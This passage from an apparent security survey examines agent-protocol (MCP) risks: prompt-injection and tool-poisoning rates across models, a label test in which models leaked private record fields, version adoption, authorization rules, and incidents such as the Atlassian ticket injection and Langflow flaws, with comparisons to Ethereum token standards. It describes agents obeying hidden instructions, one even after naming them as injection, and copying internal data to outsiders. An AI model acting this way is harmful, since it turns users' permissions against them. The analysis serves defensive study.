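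Shaikh and Montaruli reported five problems to four organisations, which rejected all five reports. MCP's SDK maintainers replied that the host application should review tool calls. The developers of LangChain, the most popular framework in the study, said that their library should pass on a server's information unchanged. Each position is defensible, but together they leave the check to whoever builds the final application, much as Zheng and colleagues found with bridges.

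### Newer models

*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) summarizes an earlier benchmark, MCPTox, in which more capable models were often easier to exploit. This suggests that progress in AI might make the problem worse. More capable models could be easier to exploit because they are better at following instructions, including those in the hidden text.

Shaikh and Montaruli's results show that this isn't inevitable:

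| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 14.5% | Claude Sonnet 5: 1.9% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2: 21.6% | Mistral Large 3: 43.7% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1: 3.6% | DeepSeek-V3.2: 44.0% |

Claude Fable 5 had the lowest rate, at 0.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 12.4%. Shaikh and Montaruli attribute such differences mainly to how much each developer invests in safety training. This is plausible, but a model can also have a low rate because it rarely manages to use tools. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how well the models performed without an attack, so DeepSeek-R1's 3.6% may reflect poor tool use more than resistance to attacks. The attacks also came from published research, which may have been in newer models' training data. An attacker who designed new attacks for a particular model would probably succeed more often.

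Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten runs, but in four of those it identified the hidden text as a prompt injection and then carried out the instruction anyway.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) also compares older and newer models, using WebMCP, a related scheme that lets web pages offer tools to agents. Across its five tests of misleading descriptions, the attacks' average success rate fell from 53% with GPT-4o to 37% with GPT-5.4, and from 26% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 18% with Claude Opus 4.6. Attacks that relied on which tools were present, rather than on how they were described, succeeded every time with all four models, so better judgement about language can't help much when an attacker controls the list of tools.

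### A label on a record

Text can have this effect even when it contains no instruction. In August 2026, Mahapatra gave models a customer record through MCP and let them either message another agent through A2A or stop (*Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration*). The policy in the prompt forbade sending sensitive content without authorisation. The ten invented records contained names, account numbers and credentials, and only the label at the top of each record changed.

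| Model | Labelled confidential | No label | Labelled public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The numbers show how often a model's message repeated at least one private detail word for word. The policy arguably allows sharing a record marked as public, so Claude Sonnet 5 may just have followed the label more faithfully than the others. But anyone who can edit the record can write the label. An NFT contract that checks an approval looks it up in its own records, where only an authorised caller could have put it, whereas these models could not verify who had marked the record as public.

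Mahapatra also tested whether a model would request an action after another agent falsely said that somebody had already approved it. No model did so in 159 attempts. But none requested the action in the harmless comparison runs either, so the test may have been too easy to refuse, and Mahapatra doesn't treat the result as evidence of resistance.

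## Five versions of MCP and the servers that run them

The July 2026 revision of MCP is the fifth version of the protocol, and most public servers don't support it yet. An agent may therefore meet servers written to any of the five:

| Version | Changes to authorization | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | None defined, so developers chose their own | First release |
| 2025-03-26 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 | New web transport, batched messages, tool annotations |
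| 2025-06-18 | MCP servers check tokens but no longer issue them, and clients must name the server a token is for | Batching removed, version stated in a header after the opening exchange |
| 2025-11-25 | Clients can request further scopes when needed and identify themselves through a web document | Experimental support for long-running tasks |
| 2026-07-28 | Clients check who issued a login response and tie credentials to their issuer | Opening exchange and sessions removed |

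The June 2025 revision made the largest change to how responsibilities are divided. A dedicated authorization server now handles logins and issues tokens (Parecki, 2025). The revision also required clients to name the intended server when requesting a token, to stop malicious servers from obtaining tokens they could use elsewhere. The November 2025 revision recommended that clients identify themselves with a published document instead of registering separately with each authorization server.

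Authorization itself is still optional, so even an up-to-date server may let anyone use its tools.

Early features could also disappear quickly. Model Context Protocol introduced batching in March 2025, and the next revision removed it twelve weeks later.

### The July 2026 revision

Under the earlier versions, a client and server first agreed on which version to use, in an exchange called the handshake. A web server could then issue a session identifier, which either tied the client to one copy of the server or required all the copies to share a record of sessions. Every request now includes its version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it.

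A server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping basket, can give the model an identifier to include in later calls. According to MCP's announcement of the release candidate, this is often better than a hidden session because the model can see the identifier and use it with other tools. But a model that has read a planted instruction might supply the wrong identifier, so the server still has to check that the basket belongs to the caller.

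The issuer check guards against mix-up attacks. A client may use many authorization servers, and a malicious one could get it to send over a login code that another server had issued. The server that issues the code can now include its name in the response, and the client MUST compare that name with the one it expected before using the code.

This protection is incomplete because the specification only recommends (SHOULD) that authorization servers include their name, and the client may proceed if it is missing. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) lists the check as required without mentioning this exception. The maintainers expect a later version to require clients to reject responses without a name.

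Clients must also register again if an MCP server moves to a different authorization server, because they are no longer allowed to reuse the old credentials. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that none of these ideas is new to OAuth. A careful developer may already have followed them, so a program's MCP version is only a rough guide to how well it handles credentials.

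The revision also requires at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. MCP has deprecated sampling, which lets servers send prompts to the client's model, and dynamic client registration, which lets unknown clients register themselves automatically. InfoQ (2026) reports that dynamic client registration is scheduled for removal after summer 2027, but it could stay longer because twelve months is only the minimum.

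The maintainers gave less notice for sessions and the handshake, setting out their plan in December 2025 and removing both the following July. Removing them from the latest specification doesn't remove them from deployed software, and the specification sets no date for retiring the older versions.

### What scans of public servers found

Researchers have scanned public servers in several ways. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Fudan University, used internet search engines to find servers. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026), from the University of Calgary, used two directories of servers. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) is a scan by an independent researcher, and *MCP Servers on the Internet* is by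 the security company Censys.

| Scan | Date | Sample | Without authentication | Static keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 live servers | 40.6% | 29.0% |
| Padilla | July 2026 | 414 servers | 91.8% without OAuth | Not separated |
| Sohail | Given as June 2025 | 76 reachable servers | 9% | Not reported |
| Censys | 28 April 2026 | 12,520 services | Not reported | Not reported |

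Padilla's figure looks much worse than Zhou and colleagues' partly because it counts servers protected by a static key as lacking OAuth. By the same definition, Zhou and colleagues' figure would be 69.6%. A static key is a fixed secret that the client sends with each request. It blocks anyone who doesn't have the key, but it gives users no standard way to log in and consent.

Sohail's low figure depends heavily on one hosting company, Smithery, which puts a login in front of the servers it hosts. Of its 56 reachable servers, 53 required authentication, compared with 10 of the 20 hosted elsewhere. The stated date is also doubtful, because Sohail sampled the official MCP registry, and Kraishan's *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found no entries there from before September 2025.

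I give the most weight to Zhou and colleagues' estimate because its sample is large and a manual review of 100 servers found only one false positive. But 40.6% overstates the danger, since most of the unprotected servers they inspected were tests or demonstrations, although one exposed more than 5,000 internal business records.

Using OAuth doesn't guarantee safety either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and supported dynamic client registration, and found at least one flaw in each. In 96.6% of them, the flaws involved dynamic client registration. Fewer than half of the OAuth servers the researchers found supported this feature, so the figure may not hold for OAuth servers in general, but it is still a good reason to deprecate the feature.

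Of the four, only Censys counted protocol versions. It found that 89.4% of services used the March 2025 version and 1.7% used a later one. These figures probably reflect the version its scanner requested, because in the old handshake a server normally agrees to the requested version if it supports it. The scanner presumably requested the March 2025 version, since Censys calls it the latest, though two newer ones existed by then.

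None of these scans compares authentication between versions, so they can't show whether servers lack protection because they are out of date or because their operators never turned it on.

### How slowly servers have moved

The best evidence on upgrades comes from Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*. They drew 1,000 web servers at random from the official registry and sent each one a new-style request and an old handshake, without credentials. They repeated this a month later:

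| What the server answered | 24 October 2026 | 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the old handshake | 499 | 400 |
| Both | 98 | 123 |
| Only the new request | 29 | 26 |
| Neither, so its version was hidden | 374 | 451 |

Among the servers that revealed a version, the share supporting only the old protocol fell from 79.7% to 72.9%. This drop overstates the number of upgrades. Only 27 servers added the new protocol, while 77 servers supporting only the old protocol stopped revealing a version, 46 of them because of connection failures at a single host.

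Even the 27 upgrades are uncertain. Sixteen were under one internet domain, and 17 of the servers had demanded credentials for the new request in October, so they may have supported it already. Excluding every server that had done so leaves 10 upgrades among 386, or 2.6%, compared with 27 among 422, or 6.4%. If a share r of the old servers upgrades each month, the time until half have done so is

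ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − r)

This gives about 10 months at the higher rate and 26 at the lower one. One month of data is a poor basis for a forecast and leaves a wide range of outcomes possible.

None of the 27 dropped the old protocol. In November, 523 of the 549 servers with a visible version (95%) still accepted the old handshake, the same share as in October. When the researchers requested the November 2025 version in that handshake, 120 of the 523 replied with a version from before June 2025, when the specification first required servers to check that a token was meant for them.

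The Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* calls the revision's adoption "unusually fast" because infrastructure companies and toolmakers announced support within days. This is compatible with the slow change in the registry, since adding support to a library doesn't update the servers built with it. Wang and colleagues report that in August, about four weeks after the release, a researcher named Sunkavalli found the new protocol on only 3 of 188 servers. The two samples differ too much to calculate a growth rate.

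Neglect of old servers can't fully explain the lag. Registry histories show that 581 of the 1,000 entries first appeared after Sunkavalli's August scan, so at most 419 were listed before it. At least 80 of the 499 old-only servers were therefore first listed after the scan, although some may have been running before they were listed.

The official libraries may be partly responsible. According to *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, Model Context Protocol's guide for the TypeScript SDK, a server or client built in the usual way keeps using the old protocol even with the newer library installed, unless its developer chooses otherwise. Client defaults also vary by language. Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions* page for PHP describes a client that tries the new protocol first, and its *Protocol Versions* page for Ruby describes one that negotiates automatically.

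### When a new client meets an old server

Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) sets out which combinations work:

| | Old server | Server with both | New server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old client | Works | Works | Fails |
| Client with both | Works on the old protocol | Works on the new protocol | Works |
| New client | Fails | Works | Works |

A client that supports both protocols tries the new one first. If the server returns an error defined by the new protocol, such as one listing the versions it supports, the client picks a supported version and tries again. If the request fails in any other way, the client generally treats the server as old and falls back to the handshake.

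Most failures in the table are harmless because the connection doesn't open. But some requests, such as a tool call, exist in both protocols, and according to the specification, an old server may process a new-style request under the old rules. This resembles the `transferFrom` function that ERC-20 and ERC-721 share. The new request does include its version, but an old server may not read the part of the request that contains it.

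Falling back doesn't necessarily disable the new authorization checks. In the TypeScript SDK, the issuer check and the rules on storing credentials are separate settings that work with every version of the protocol. But developers have to enable them, so a client can use the new protocol and still skip a check that the specification requires.

Fallback does bring back other risks. Under the new protocol, the TypeScript client ignores requests that a server initiates, and a server that needs something from the user has to request it in its reply to a call. Under the old protocol, the server can initiate requests. If the client supports sampling, these include the prompts that Maloyan and Namiot's attacks exploited. A malicious server could pretend to support only the old protocol to regain this ability.

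Servers may also protect the old handshake less strictly than the new request. In October, 37 of the servers Wang and colleagues studied required credentials for the new request but completed the old handshake without them. The researchers didn't try to use any tools, so the servers might have asked for credentials later. Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions*, also for the TypeScript SDK, sensibly forbids a client from falling back to the old handshake when a server asks for credentials. The client must first supply them or stop.

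Developers can prevent fallback by making the client accept only the new version. Based on the November figures, such a client couldn't connect to 400 of the 549 servers with a visible version. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping fallback for clients that need to reach many servers. For an agent that uses a few known servers and handles sensitive data, accepting only the new version seems better.

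A client can also stay on the old protocol by mistake. To save time, it may cache the result that a server supported only the old protocol and skip the test on later connections. If the server has since added the new protocol but kept the old one, the client still connects over the old one without an error. The SDK leaves the application to decide when to test again.

### Servers compared with token contracts

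A deployed token contract usually can't change, so its old behaviour lasts as long as people use it. CryptoKitties still has an interface from before the final ERC-721 standard of 2018, and USDT's transfer functions still return nothing. The oldest MCP version is two years old, so no MCP server can have been out of date for nearly as long as these contracts.

Judging by these data, old behaviour stays in use longer in individual token contracts than in individual MCP servers. MCP servers also disappear more easily, whereas an abandoned token contract remains on the blockchain and keeps accepting calls. Padilla found that 41.6% of 464 servers were gone three days later, though temporary outages may account for some of these.

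Old behaviour can persist for years even in software that can be updated. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 51 Python applications in which 49 still worked with Python 2 about eight years after Python 3 appeared. They also cite another study that found outdated drafts of QUIC, an internet transport protocol, in use for up to four years.

MCP developers do update their servers. Kraishan counted 72,606 published versions of 21,643 servers in the registry by August 2026, an average of 3.4 each. But developers can update a server's features without adopting the new protocol version, and operators have a reason to keep the old one for compatibility. Updates also create a problem that fixed contracts avoid, because a tool can change after users have approved it.

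### Other agent standards

MCP's own versions seem to cause more incompatibility than its rivals do. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) calls MCP "the industry standard" for connecting agents to applications. Anthropic created MCP, so it isn't a neutral source, but the SDK downloads also suggest heavy use. The downloads include repeated automatic installations, though, and don't measure how many agents depend on MCP.

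A2A, the best known of the other protocols, mostly complements MCP, because it passes tasks between agents, while MCP connects an agent to its tools. Software can use both, as in Mahapatra's tests.

Function-calling formats work at a different level from MCP. Model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic each define how an application describes tools to their models and how the models request a call. These formats are still necessary in late 2026 because an MCP host has to translate a server's tools into its model's format. The formats contain much the same information under different field names, but the translation can change what the model receives, for example if a framework drops a tool with a duplicate name.

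Two programs on the same version of MCP can also differ in which extensions they support. Interactive interfaces and long-running tasks are now optional extensions with their own version numbers. If only one side supports an extension, that side MUST either fall back to the core protocol or reject the request with an error. ERC-721 has no equivalent rule for its extensions.

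## Security incidents involving permissions that agents inherited

Updating an agent to the latest version of MCP doesn't reduce the permissions it already holds. Often nobody chose those permissions for the task, and the agent inherited them from a user, a server or another agent. In five of six public cases from 2025 and 2026, the flaw was an ordinary bug, and inherited permissions determined how much damage it could do.

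### How agents come to hold more authority than they need

Local Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers usually run with all the rights of the person who starts them. *Security Best Practices*, a companion to the MCP specification, says that an application that installs local servers with one click MUST first show the user the exact command and get approval. It says only that the application SHOULD run the server in a sandbox, which would limit the files and network connections the server can reach. Without a sandbox, a user who approves the command lets the server do nearly anything the user can.

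Access tokens for remote servers can be too broad. If a server refuses a client's first request without naming the required scopes, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification directs the client to request every scope the server supports. According to the specification, the user and the authorization server can then settle on suitable permissions at the consent screen, and this approach follows the principle of least privilege, which holds that a program should have only the authority it needs.

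That description is too favorable. The same guidance warns that users turn down consent screens that list too many scopes, and the users who accept are unlikely to know which scopes the task needs. It also calls publishing every possible scope a common mistake. If a server does this and doesn't specify a scope when it refuses a request, a client that follows the rules will request every published scope.

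Some servers use their own credentials for every caller. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) describes tools that accept file paths, web addresses or database queries and act on them with the server's credentials. The database can identify only the server, so every caller gets the same access unless the server checks what each one is allowed to do.

Agents also pass authority to other agents. Claude Code, for example, can start sub-agents that each handle part of a job and report back. According to Anthropic's current product documentation, *Create custom subagents*, a sub-agent inherits the main conversation's built-in tools and MCP tools unless its definition restricts them.

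Claude Code does withhold a few tools, including the one for asking the user a question, from nearly all sub-agents. Sub-agents run in the background by default, and those that do also lose all but about twenty of the built-in tools. They keep the command line and every MCP tool, though, and the MCP tools may give them access to a mail account or a company database. A fork, which continues from the existing conversation, gets the same tools as its parent. Two built-in sub-agents, Explore and Plan, can't edit files.

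Developers can restrict a Claude Code sub-agent by listing its permitted tools in a field called `tools`. If a developer misspells every tool in the list, Claude Code usually won't start the sub-agent. But if the developer misspells the name of the field, Claude Code ignores the field without reporting an error, and the sub-agent inherits all of its parent agent's tools. A sub-agent meant only to read files could then edit them too.

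### One file out of 200

Suppose a user may read 200 files and edit 20 of them. An agent with the user's login has 220 permissions, counting reading and editing separately. The user asks it to summarise one file, which requires only one permission, so the surplus is

200 + 20 − 1 = 219

Narrower grants reduce the surplus:

| What the agent receives | Files it may read | Files it may edit | Surplus permissions |
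|---|---|---|---|
| The user's full login | 200 | 20 | 219 |
| A read-only token | 200 | 0 | 199 |
| A read-only token for a folder of ten files | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Permission to read the one file | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The extra permissions do no harm as long as the agent does what the user wants. But suppose the file came from a supplier, who hid an instruction in it to send back the contents of a second file that the agent is allowed to read and the supplier is not. If the agent obeys, it uses the user's authority on the supplier's behalf, which makes it a confused deputy. The file service would allow the request because the agent has permission to read the second file.

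A read-only token removes 20 of the 219 surplus permissions, though these are probably the most dangerous. Scopes such as `files:read` usually specify a kind of action, not particular files, so restricting the agent to one file would require finer scopes or an additional check by the server.

If the agent gives the job to a sub-agent with default settings, the sub-agent receives the same file tools and so the same unneeded permissions. This would still satisfy the delegation principle that Zheng and Zhang formalised, which only stops an agent from passing on more permissions than it has.

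### Confused deputies and token passthrough in MCP's guidance

MCP's guidance uses the term "confused deputy" for a narrower problem involving proxy servers. Such a proxy connects many MCP clients to another company's service but identifies itself to that service as a single client. Once a user has consented, the service may record the consent and skip the prompt next time. If the proxy also lets unknown clients register themselves, a malicious client may be able to use consent that the user gave to a different client.

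To prevent this, the proxy MUST keep a record of which clients each user has approved, and ask for the user's approval before connecting a new one. The consent page MUST show the client's name, the scopes it requests and the address that will receive the tokens. The problem should also become rarer as developers stop using dynamic client registration, which is deprecated in MCP. PolicyLayer, a company that sells security products for agents, knew of no named victim as of April 2026.

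These measures don't help with the supplier's file, because the user has knowingly approved the client and the file misleads the client, not the user.

Token passthrough is a different mistake, in which an MCP server accepts a token meant for another service and forwards it unchanged. Suppose the server limits how many files a client can read per hour from the file service. The client's token works on the file service directly, so the client can bypass the server and its limit. The file service's logs may also attribute requests to the wrong program, which makes an incident harder to investigate.

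The specification forbids this, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* repeats the ban, so the server needs a separate token for the file service. But that token can still be too broad. If the server needs one file and the token covers all 200, the server can read 199 files it doesn't need, even though it has followed the rule.

Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the July 2026 revision created another way to misuse authority by replacing sessions with identifiers, such as basket numbers. Kale calls an identifier that an attacker has planted or read "a valid credential".

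It is one only if the server treats it as one, which MCP's guidance forbids. The previous version's guidance had a similar rule that servers MUST NOT use sessions for authentication (Model Context Protocol), so the duty isn't as new as Kale suggests. Kale is right that each server's developer has to carry it out, and some will probably forget.

### Asana's cross-customer exposure, June 2025

Asana, which makes project-management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025. On 4 June it found a bug that could have shown users other organisations' data, and took the server offline. UpGuard (2025) reports no sign that anyone exploited the bug or viewed another organisation's data. The bug affected about 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*.

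Asana blamed its own code and promised customers a full report on request. UpGuard says the exposed data lay within "the MCP user's permissions", and BeyondMachines' *Asana reports logic flaw in AI integration feature exposing customer data* adds that the bug gave nobody broader rights than they had in their own organisation. Neither source makes clear whose permissions set the limit. If the limit was set by the permissions of the person whose data leaked, a customer who had connected an account with access to two projects risked much less than one who had connected an administrator's account.

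This was an ordinary bug that a website or mobile app could also have had. The MCP standard wasn't at fault, because it doesn't govern how a company keeps its customers' records apart.

Asana corrected the code, notified customers on 16 June and restored the server the next day. It had customers reconnect manually so that they would know about the problem before using the server again. UpGuard commends the company's openness, but customers waited 12 days for the notice. Meanwhile, Asana's status page described the shutdown as maintenance, according to the copy of the page in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025).

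### Atlassian's support tickets, June 2025

Two weeks after Asana found its bug, researchers at the security company Cato Networks published an attack on the MCP server of Atlassian, whose software many companies use for support tickets (summarised in Willison, 2025). An outsider submits a ticket that contains hidden instructions. When an employee uses an AI agent to process the ticket, the agent follows the instructions with the employee's privileges and may copy internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it.

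This was a demonstration, and Willison mentions no real victims. It is a composition failure. Of the six cases, it is the only one in which inherited permission was the central problem. The ticket system accepted a ticket from the public, the MCP server enforced the employee's access rights, and the agent read what the employee asked it to read. The ticket has the same role as the supplier's file.

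MCP didn't cause the problem, but none of its rules stops an agent from treating text in a ticket as an instruction. There was also no faulty line of code to correct. In a note to customers, Atlassian called the use of MCP clients with its products "a customer-elected action" and recommended precautions. That puts most of the responsibility on customers, even though Atlassian says it released its own server to give them a trusted one to experiment with.

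### Sign-in addresses in mcp-remote and OpenCode

OpenCode is a coding agent made by Anomaly. When a developer signs in to a remote MCP server, the server supplies the web address of the sign-in page and OpenCode opens it in a browser. On Windows, including Windows Subsystem for Linux, OpenCode put this address into a system command without sanitizing it. A malicious server could therefore run its own commands with the developer's permissions.

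The flaw affected OpenCode versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32, and only when a developer started a sign-in, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026). The article mentions no victims. It traces the flaw to a widely used package for opening browsers. The package's developers had fixed the problem after someone reported the risk in 2023, but OpenCode still used an older release.

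Pillar Security, which found the flaw, reported it on 29 August 2026, and Anomaly released a fix on 28 September. But Anomaly described the change as a reorganisation of code and published no advisory, so security scanners don't flag the vulnerable versions. Anomaly considers user-configured MCP servers to be "outside our trust boundary".

Users do choose which servers to add, so this position isn't absurd. But it assumes that a server stays as trustworthy as it was when the user added it. As The Hacker News points out, an attacker could later take over a trustworthy server, or its domain could get a new owner. Adding a server to a list also shouldn't give its operator control of the user's computer.

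OpenCode broke a clear rule in MCP's guidance that clients MUST NOT open sign-in addresses with shell commands. The rule may have been added after Anomaly's developers wrote the code, since the summary of an earlier edition in spinchange's *lit mcp security best practices* mentions five categories of threat, while the current edition covers about ten. Passing untrusted text to a command line would be wrong even if MCP didn't exist, so this was mainly an ordinary bug.

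In July 2025, mcp-remote, which connects local clients to remote servers, had an almost identical flaw that did get a public identifier, CVE-2025-6514. Accepting only ordinary web addresses, a common precaution that MCP's guidance also requires, wouldn't have stopped the attack on OpenCode, because the malicious address used HTTPS like any ordinary one.

### Langflow's automatic login, 2026

Langflow is an open-source tool for building agents, and IBM handles its vulnerability reports. It can offer users' workflows as MCP tools. It also has a setting that logs in every visitor without a password, as a superuser with full administrative rights. This setting was on by default up to version 1.12.8, although its description in the code included a warning that it was only for development.

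The setting led to a series of flaws. IBM's *Security Bulletin* on one of them describes a 365-day superuser token that Langflow issued to anyone who could reach the server. According to Trent, earlier fixes shortened the token's lifetime, but Langflow still issued it to strangers.

In July 2026, IBM disclosed that outsiders could run their own code on servers using versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 by combining the automatic login with another function (IBM, 2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in August, making it the only one of the six with evidence of real attacks.

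A second bulletin, on 28 October, describes two critical flaws in every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). Attackers can exploit both without an account. One lets them bypass the login, and the other lets them run code on the server through the list of MCP tools. IBM didn't specify whether servers with automatic login switched off are also vulnerable.

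The only fix is version 1.13.0, which Langflow's developers released six days before the bulletin and which turns automatic login off by default. Users need to prepare their accounts for password login before upgrading, or they may lock themselves out. As of early November, nobody had publicly confirmed an attack that used the two new flaws, but Trent notes that attackers used an older Langflow flaw in ransomware campaigns. An attacker who controls a Langflow server can also use the keys to AI models, tool credentials and connections to internal systems that, according to Trent, these servers commonly hold.

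The July flaw had little to do with MCP, since neither of the functions it combined was part of the protocol. The October case is less clear. Authorization is optional in MCP, and MCP's guidance requires servers to verify every request only if they implement it. The standard therefore did not firmly require Langflow's developers to close the gap. But Langflow had a login that its default setting defeated, so this was also an ordinary bug.

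### Where the standard was at fault

| Case | Authority involved | Known harm | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asana, June 2025 | Users' access to their organisations' projects | Possible exposure of data | Ordinary bug |
| Atlassian, June 2025 | An employee's access to internal data | None, a demonstration | Combined components |
| mcp-remote, July 2025 | The user's account on the computer | None mentioned by The Hacker News | Ordinary bug |
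| Langflow, July 2026 | Superuser rights and stored credentials | Attacks, extent unknown | Ordinary bug |
| OpenCode, September 2026 | The developer's account on the computer | None mentioned by The Hacker News | Ordinary bug that also broke MCP's guidance |
| Langflow, October 2026 | Superuser rights and stored credentials | None confirmed by early November | Ordinary bug |

None of the six incidents happened mainly because the standard left something undefined. The two that come closest are Atlassian's, in which no rule made anyone responsible for the check, and Langflow's October flaws.

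Six cases are too few to show what usually goes wrong, and ordinary bugs are probably overrepresented in public advisories. A company can issue an advisory when it has a corrected version for people to install, but Atlassian had nothing to correct. If an agent misuses permissions it legitimately holds, the request looks normal in the logs, and the victim may never find out.

The inherited permissions made the bugs more harmful but didn't cause them. If OpenCode had opened its sign-in pages from a sandbox with access to one project folder, a malicious server could have reached little beyond that folder.

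Kale relays a broader accusation against the standard from the security company OX Security, which reported that a design flaw in how MCP clients start and communicate with local servers put up to 200,000 servers at risk. That figure estimates exposure and does not count attacks. Model Context Protocol maintains that this mechanism "is not inherently vulnerable" and warns only about services that start local servers on behalf of other programs. Both positions have some merit. Starting a program from a command is safe if the user chose the command, but an application that accepts commands from elsewhere can run an attacker's program.

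### How these permissions compare with token approvals

A client's access token resembles the blanket approval that NFT owners give with `setApprovalForAll`. Both are often broader than one task requires, both remain in force after the task is done, and people forget them. The main differences are in how they end and whether anyone can undo the damage:

| | Blanket NFT approval | Access token | Local server with the user's login |
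|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | All the owner's tokens in one contract | The scopes the user accepted | Nearly everything the user can do |
| When it ends | When the owner revokes it | When it expires or someone revokes it | When the program stops |
| Who can end it for all users at once | Usually nobody | The service that issued it | Nobody |
| What remains after misuse | A transfer that usually stands | Copied data, and changes that a backup may reverse | The same |

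Central control was useful to Asana because taking one server offline disconnected every customer who used it, including those who had forgotten about the connection. NFT owners had no such protection in the thefts involving old OpenSea listings, because each seller had to revoke their own approval. Companies can also end old connections by retiring a server. Asana scheduled its original MCP server for shutdown in 2026 and warned that clients would lose access unless their developers updated them.

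Central revocation can miss some credentials, though. Ngoroth reported in *API Access Revoked*, a post on Asana's forum, that the MCP connection had stopped working while a personal access token still gave access to the same company's data. That probably did no harm, since the fault was in the MCP server. But if an agent has leaked a user's credentials, the user has to remember and revoke every one of them.

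Expiry dates help only if tokens expire soon. Langflow's token lasted 365 days, which would have been long enough for most people to forget the project it was for. Broad tokens are also harder to revoke. According to the Model Context Protocol, revoking a token with maximum privileges disrupts every workflow that relies on it, so an administrator may hesitate when speed matters most. Several narrow tokens would avoid this, but users would see more consent screens.

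Revoking a token or an approval doesn't undo what somebody has already done with it. ERC-721 has no function for reversing a theft, but a stolen NFT stays visible on the blockchain and the thief can send it back. This happened with almost all the NFTs stolen from TreasureDAO. Nobody can return information this way, so after its bug, Asana could only ask customers to check what they had received through the MCP server and delete anything that wasn't theirs.

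## How Ethereum and agent developers review and audit their standards

Reviewers should catch ordinary bugs like those at Asana and Langflow. Ethereum's advantage over the agent world in doing this is smaller than it looks. Ethereum developers debate standards in public, and an industry of auditors checks contracts before launch. But MCP's maintainers now require more of a new rule than Ethereum requires of a new token standard, and whether a project has been audited is a poor guide to whether it will lose money.

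### How a token standard becomes final

Anyone can propose an ERC. Becze and Jameson set out the stages it passes through:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Draft | An editor accepts the proposal once its format is right |
| Review | The author asks for peer review |
| Last Call | The author sets a closing date, typically 14 days away |
| Final | The text freezes, apart from corrections and clarifications |

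If somebody finds during Last Call that a requirement has to change, the proposal returns to Review. Qi and colleagues say Review lasts at least 45 days, but the current rules set no minimum.

Nobody votes on an ERC. The editors check that it is complete and makes technical sense, and can return it for revision, but they "don't pass judgment" on whether Ethereum needs it. Negative feedback may keep a proposal in Draft. The strictest requirement is a section on security, which "the reviewers" must consider sufficient before the proposal can become final. The rules don't specify who these reviewers are or how many there must be. Opponents can always submit a competing proposal, which helps explain why several NFT standards do the same job.

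Changes to the blockchain itself are much harder to finalize. Developers of the software that runs Ethereum's nodes discuss them on regular calls, look for "rough consensus", and have to implement a change before it can become final. An ERC doesn't need this agreement because nodes never check for compliance with it. Its author can also leave out test cases and sample code. Ethereum's reputation for consensus probably owes more to the process for changing the blockchain than to the ERC process, which produces NFT standards.

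### Five people in a thread

Of the 213 NFT proposals that Qi and colleagues collected, 76 (36%) have a single author and another 47 (22%) have two. Of the 445 authors, 379 worked on only one proposal. The median discussion on the Ethereum Magicians forum drew six replies from five people, and 68% of the threads were active for less than a month. One co-author of the study, Victor Zhou, is an EIP editor and so takes part in the process it examines.

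Some proposals attract far more discussion than the median. One proposal, for tokens permanently tied to a single account, drew more than 100 replies from over 30 people between 2022 and 2024. The median combines abandoned drafts with final standards, which may have had more discussion, and leaves out comments on GitHub. The researchers' dataset contains only 121 threads for the 213 proposals.

A small group can write a good standard, but five people are unlikely to know every wallet, marketplace and extension that will use it. Even expertise in both specifications being combined may not be enough. The person who wrote the Multicall proposal had also helped write ERC-2771, but the proposal didn't mention the conflict between the two that led to the thirdweb flaw.

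### Do audits prevent losses?

In this industry, an audit is a paid review of a project's code, usually before launch. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) compared 23,818 published audit findings with 218 thefts from January 2022 to March 2026. The thefts cost about $7.76 billion. Of the 218 projects, 105 (48%) had undergone at least one public audit, and these accounted for about 55% of the losses.

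The audited projects' share of the losses depends heavily on one theft, the $1.44 billion taken from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Without that theft, the share falls to about 45%.

Neither share shows whether audits work, because the answer depends on how many projects get audits in the first place. If a is the share of all projects with an audit, then an audited project's risk relative to an unaudited one is

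(105 ÷ a) ÷ (113 ÷ (1 − a))

| Share of all projects with an audit | Relative risk of an audited project |
|---|---|
| 20% | 3.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 |
| 80% | 0.2 |

The 105 thefts are therefore consistent with audits either cutting the risk by three-quarters or nearly quadrupling it. Beyer is right not to conclude from them that audits are useless.

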